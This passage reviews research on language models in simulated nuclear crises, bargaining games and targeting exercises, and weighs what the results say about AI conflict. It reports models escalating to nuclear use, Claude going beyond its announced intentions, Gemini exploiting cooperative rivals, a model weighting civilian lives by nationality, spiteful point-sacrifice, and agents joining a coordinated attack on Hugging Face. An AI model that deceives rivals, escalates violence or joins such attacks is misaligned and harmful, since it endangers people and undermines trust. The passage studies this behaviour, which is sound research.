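Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme action, to imitate accidents. (A few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but the main text explains that it had chosen something less.)

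No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

The rules explain much of these results. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Strategic threats counted in full only if somebody had already used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won.

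Payne stresses that in the game, one side's gain is the other's loss. For players that care only about winning, no outcome is better for both than another, so *Conflict isn't Costly* is true of them by design. Players that cared about their countries would have preferred a joint withdrawal to a nuclear exchange. We can't tell from the rate of nuclear use which kind of player the models were, because Payne didn't separately vary what fighting would cost each side or its civilians.

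The lack of concessions is ambiguous for the same reason. A player that conceded while its opponent attacked lost territory, and players had no way to make a binding agreement. Payne compares the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which even players that want peace may fail to reach it. He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

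GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 450 is the first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 is full nuclear war, its highest action in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but six of its eight games with deadlines. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. One gave the whole prize to whoever held more territory at the end, and another included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

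He also notes that 21 games are too few to establish every finding. In the earlier final-demand problem, moderate spite raised the risk of a fight from 25% to 40%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 150 games in each condition.

### When models show restraint

In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself. Over 40 turns, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory. But two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven, so playing against a copy isn't enough to produce peace. GPT-5.2's restraint also let other models exploit it in the games without deadlines, much as agents in the bargaining model get worse terms when their rivals know they are more averse to fighting.

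League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found more restraint when they let AI players set their own goals. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the players avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

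This pattern fits the bargaining model. Giving Red more weapons changes its strength, which moves the bargaining range without necessarily shrinking it. Telling Red to settle the dispute on its own terms makes a compromise count as failure, so Red becomes more like an unforgiving agent. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, including that players could describe any move they liked instead of picking from a list, and they caution that they don't know which difference mattered.

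A much larger study also found that models seldom chose to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses in total.

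In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. When added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of answers with nuclear threats or strikes rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

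GPT-5.2 took part in both Jensen and colleagues' study and Payne's. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the first, but used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with deadlines in the second. Some difference is expected, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. But games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about one game in five. Most of the gap must come from the rules, the scenarios or the way the players provoked each other.

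The answer format can also make a model seem to reject any agreement when it is rejecting only an unconditional one. In scenarios about arms control, Jensen and colleagues let models choose only between cooperating and not cooperating, and GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate in about 70% of their answers. When the researchers repeated a sample of these questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.

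Agents that show restraint in these experiments usually just stop short of the worst outcome. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and the conflict most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage. Those outcomes are far better than all-out war, but both sides would presumably have preferred to reach them without the damage.

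It is also hard to judge how aggressive a model is without seeing what people would do under the same rules, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

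### How models treat harm to civilians

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how much civilian harm models accept when they choose targets in a simulated conflict. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. It also scored higher on a measure of civilian casualties, averaging 28.4 compared with 17.6. A researcher would have to vary the harm while keeping the military advantage the same to learn whether models ignore the harm or accept it for that advantage.

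An informal experiment comes closer to this by varying whose civilians would die. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), Samuel Fitoussi asked models to lead a fictional country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The only way to prevent the attack was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French, 21 when they were from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Four models from other developers ordered the strike most of the time, whatever the enemy civilians' nationality.

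Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they may depend on the wording of a single scenario. Fitoussi also found a weaker version of the pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5 but did not find it in Claude Opus 5.5. If the result holds up, the weight w that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives to human losses depends on who would suffer them, so no single number can describe it. The experiment can't show how the model would bargain, because the enemy had nothing to offer and no settlement was possible.

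*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute between AI models over the sovereignty of Greenland, with more than 100,000 recorded actions. Escalation included economic pressure, harsh rhetoric and leaving an alliance, as well as military moves. The models escalated much less when the scenario emphasised legal norms and self-determination. This suggests that a prompt can make some losses more prominent to a model, but a model that cared consistently about people's rights should need fewer reminders.

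### Bargaining, retaliation and cooperation

Simpler games can measure how much an agent would give up to hurt a rival, but only if hurting the rival lowers the agent's own payoff. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. According to Payne's summary, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile opponents, while Claude adapted more flexibly.

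This retaliation is poor evidence of spite, because a model gains immediately by betraying the other player. The model may be retaliating to protect itself or to discourage further betrayals. The *neuralFOMO* experiment on envy is more informative, because Qwen-3-30B gave up its own points to lower its opponent's score.

An experiment could separate revenge from deterrence by letting a player give up one point to take three from an opponent that has cheated it. If the player does so in the last round, against an opponent it will never meet again and with nobody else watching, the punishment brings it no future benefit. Varying the number of points it must give up would show how much it is willing to sacrifice. The player might still be following a norm of fairness, so the researcher would also need to see whether it hurts opponents that haven't cheated.

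Larger groups of agents can fail to cooperate without any hostility. Hammond and colleagues discuss simulations in which language models shared a resource, such as a fishery, and usually exhausted it. All the agents lost by this, so it was a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense. A more patient group could have kept the resource and earned more, so such failures support *Capabilities aren't Sufficient* for those models.

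Agents can also cooperate well in ways that harm people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident provides little evidence about agents with opposed goals.

### Role-play and the texts models learn from

A model in a war game may be predicting how a character in a story would act. Panda and Reddie offer one reason to expect such characters to escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to end a war or tolerate defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed. They express their doubts in private, so language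 models can't learn from them.

Panda and Reddie object to using games between language models in place of games with human players, since they show how models behave and not how people would. This is a strong objection to predicting human wars from such games, but not to using them to study how AI agents behave. Their account of the training texts is more relevant to that purpose, because if models escalate by imitating strategists, their choices may be weak evidence of how they would act in a dispute of their own.

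The training texts probably can't fully explain the models' behavior. League and Dawson saw their AI players avoid war until Red received an explicit objective. They suggest that a game's objectives matter more than any disposition of the models, but admit that they did too few runs to rule out the other explanation. Payne reports that his three models behaved very differently from one another, although he gave them the same country profiles and scenarios.

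Payne's instructions described one leader as cautious and intellectual, and the other as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it was playing the second leader. Payne replies that each model's style persisted whichever side it played. The roles therefore probably don't fully explain the differences between models, though they may still have made the games more violent.

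Some of the scenarios came close to recommending escalation. In one, models were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, they were told that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that leaders facing national annihilation had to consider all options. A model that follows such instructions may be showing obedience rather than a preference for fighting, though obedience also matters for safety.

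Models may also tailor their answers to the country they are advising. Jensen and colleagues found that, averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of recommendations for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. In a sample of responses the researchers examined in detail, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If the models were trying to give advice that suited each government, the differences reflect their beliefs about governments more than their own attitude to war.

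*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Neither result establishes what the models would do with real weapons, because the refusals may be a trained habit and the moves in the game harmed nobody.

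Economists usually trust choices more than statements because choices have consequences for the person making them. A language model loses nothing when a fictional city is destroyed, so its moves in a game are weaker evidence than a person's choices with real money. The models' explanations don't solve this problem. Payne had the models write down their assessments before choosing, which makes it less likely that they invented reasons afterwards, but GPT-5.2 often recognised that its restraint was failing and kept showing restraint anyway.

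In some war games, a language model also acts as referee and decides what each move leads to. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that escalation can then come from the referee. If one model orders a naval patrol and the referee decides that the patrol has provoked an attack, the war is weak evidence of the first model's preferences. Matlin thinks open-ended war games are useful for exposing failures in AI agents that influence decisions, but can't establish that an agent is safe. By the same reasoning, League and Dawson's peaceful games don't show that their models would remain peaceful in other conditions.

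### From present models to more capable agents

The argument about advanced AI assumes that agents pursue fairly stable goals, but the models in these experiments often give different answers to the same prompt. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. For 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An agent that maximised a fixed utility function would give different answers to the same question only if it was indifferent between them.

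The language a model reasons in can have a similar effect. Touchent gave the models a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation, in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and asked for a single decision in the tenth. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The losses from a strike were the same in both languages, so these models can't have been giving those losses a constant weight.

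More capable agents may be more consistent, but they won't necessarily be more restrained. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers about escalation. It chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

Present models also lack the tools that best support the optimistic case for AI cooperation. Payne's players couldn't read each other's code, bind themselves to a treaty or build a joint successor. They could only announce their intentions, and at the higher levels of escalation Claude went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. The results therefore can't refute the claim that more advanced agents with better tools would avoid conflicts that hurt them all.

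Researchers could make such tests more realistic by placing the dispute inside ordinary work. For example, two agents could each have a task to finish on a server that also runs other people's jobs. Either agent could propose a schedule or try to lock out the other, which would set back both tasks. Researchers could vary how much a lockout would delay the agent's own task, its rival's task and the other people's jobs, using copies of those jobs so that nobody was harmed. If agents agreed on a schedule when their own tasks were at risk but ignored delays to everyone else, they would be avoiding only the conflicts that harmed themselves.
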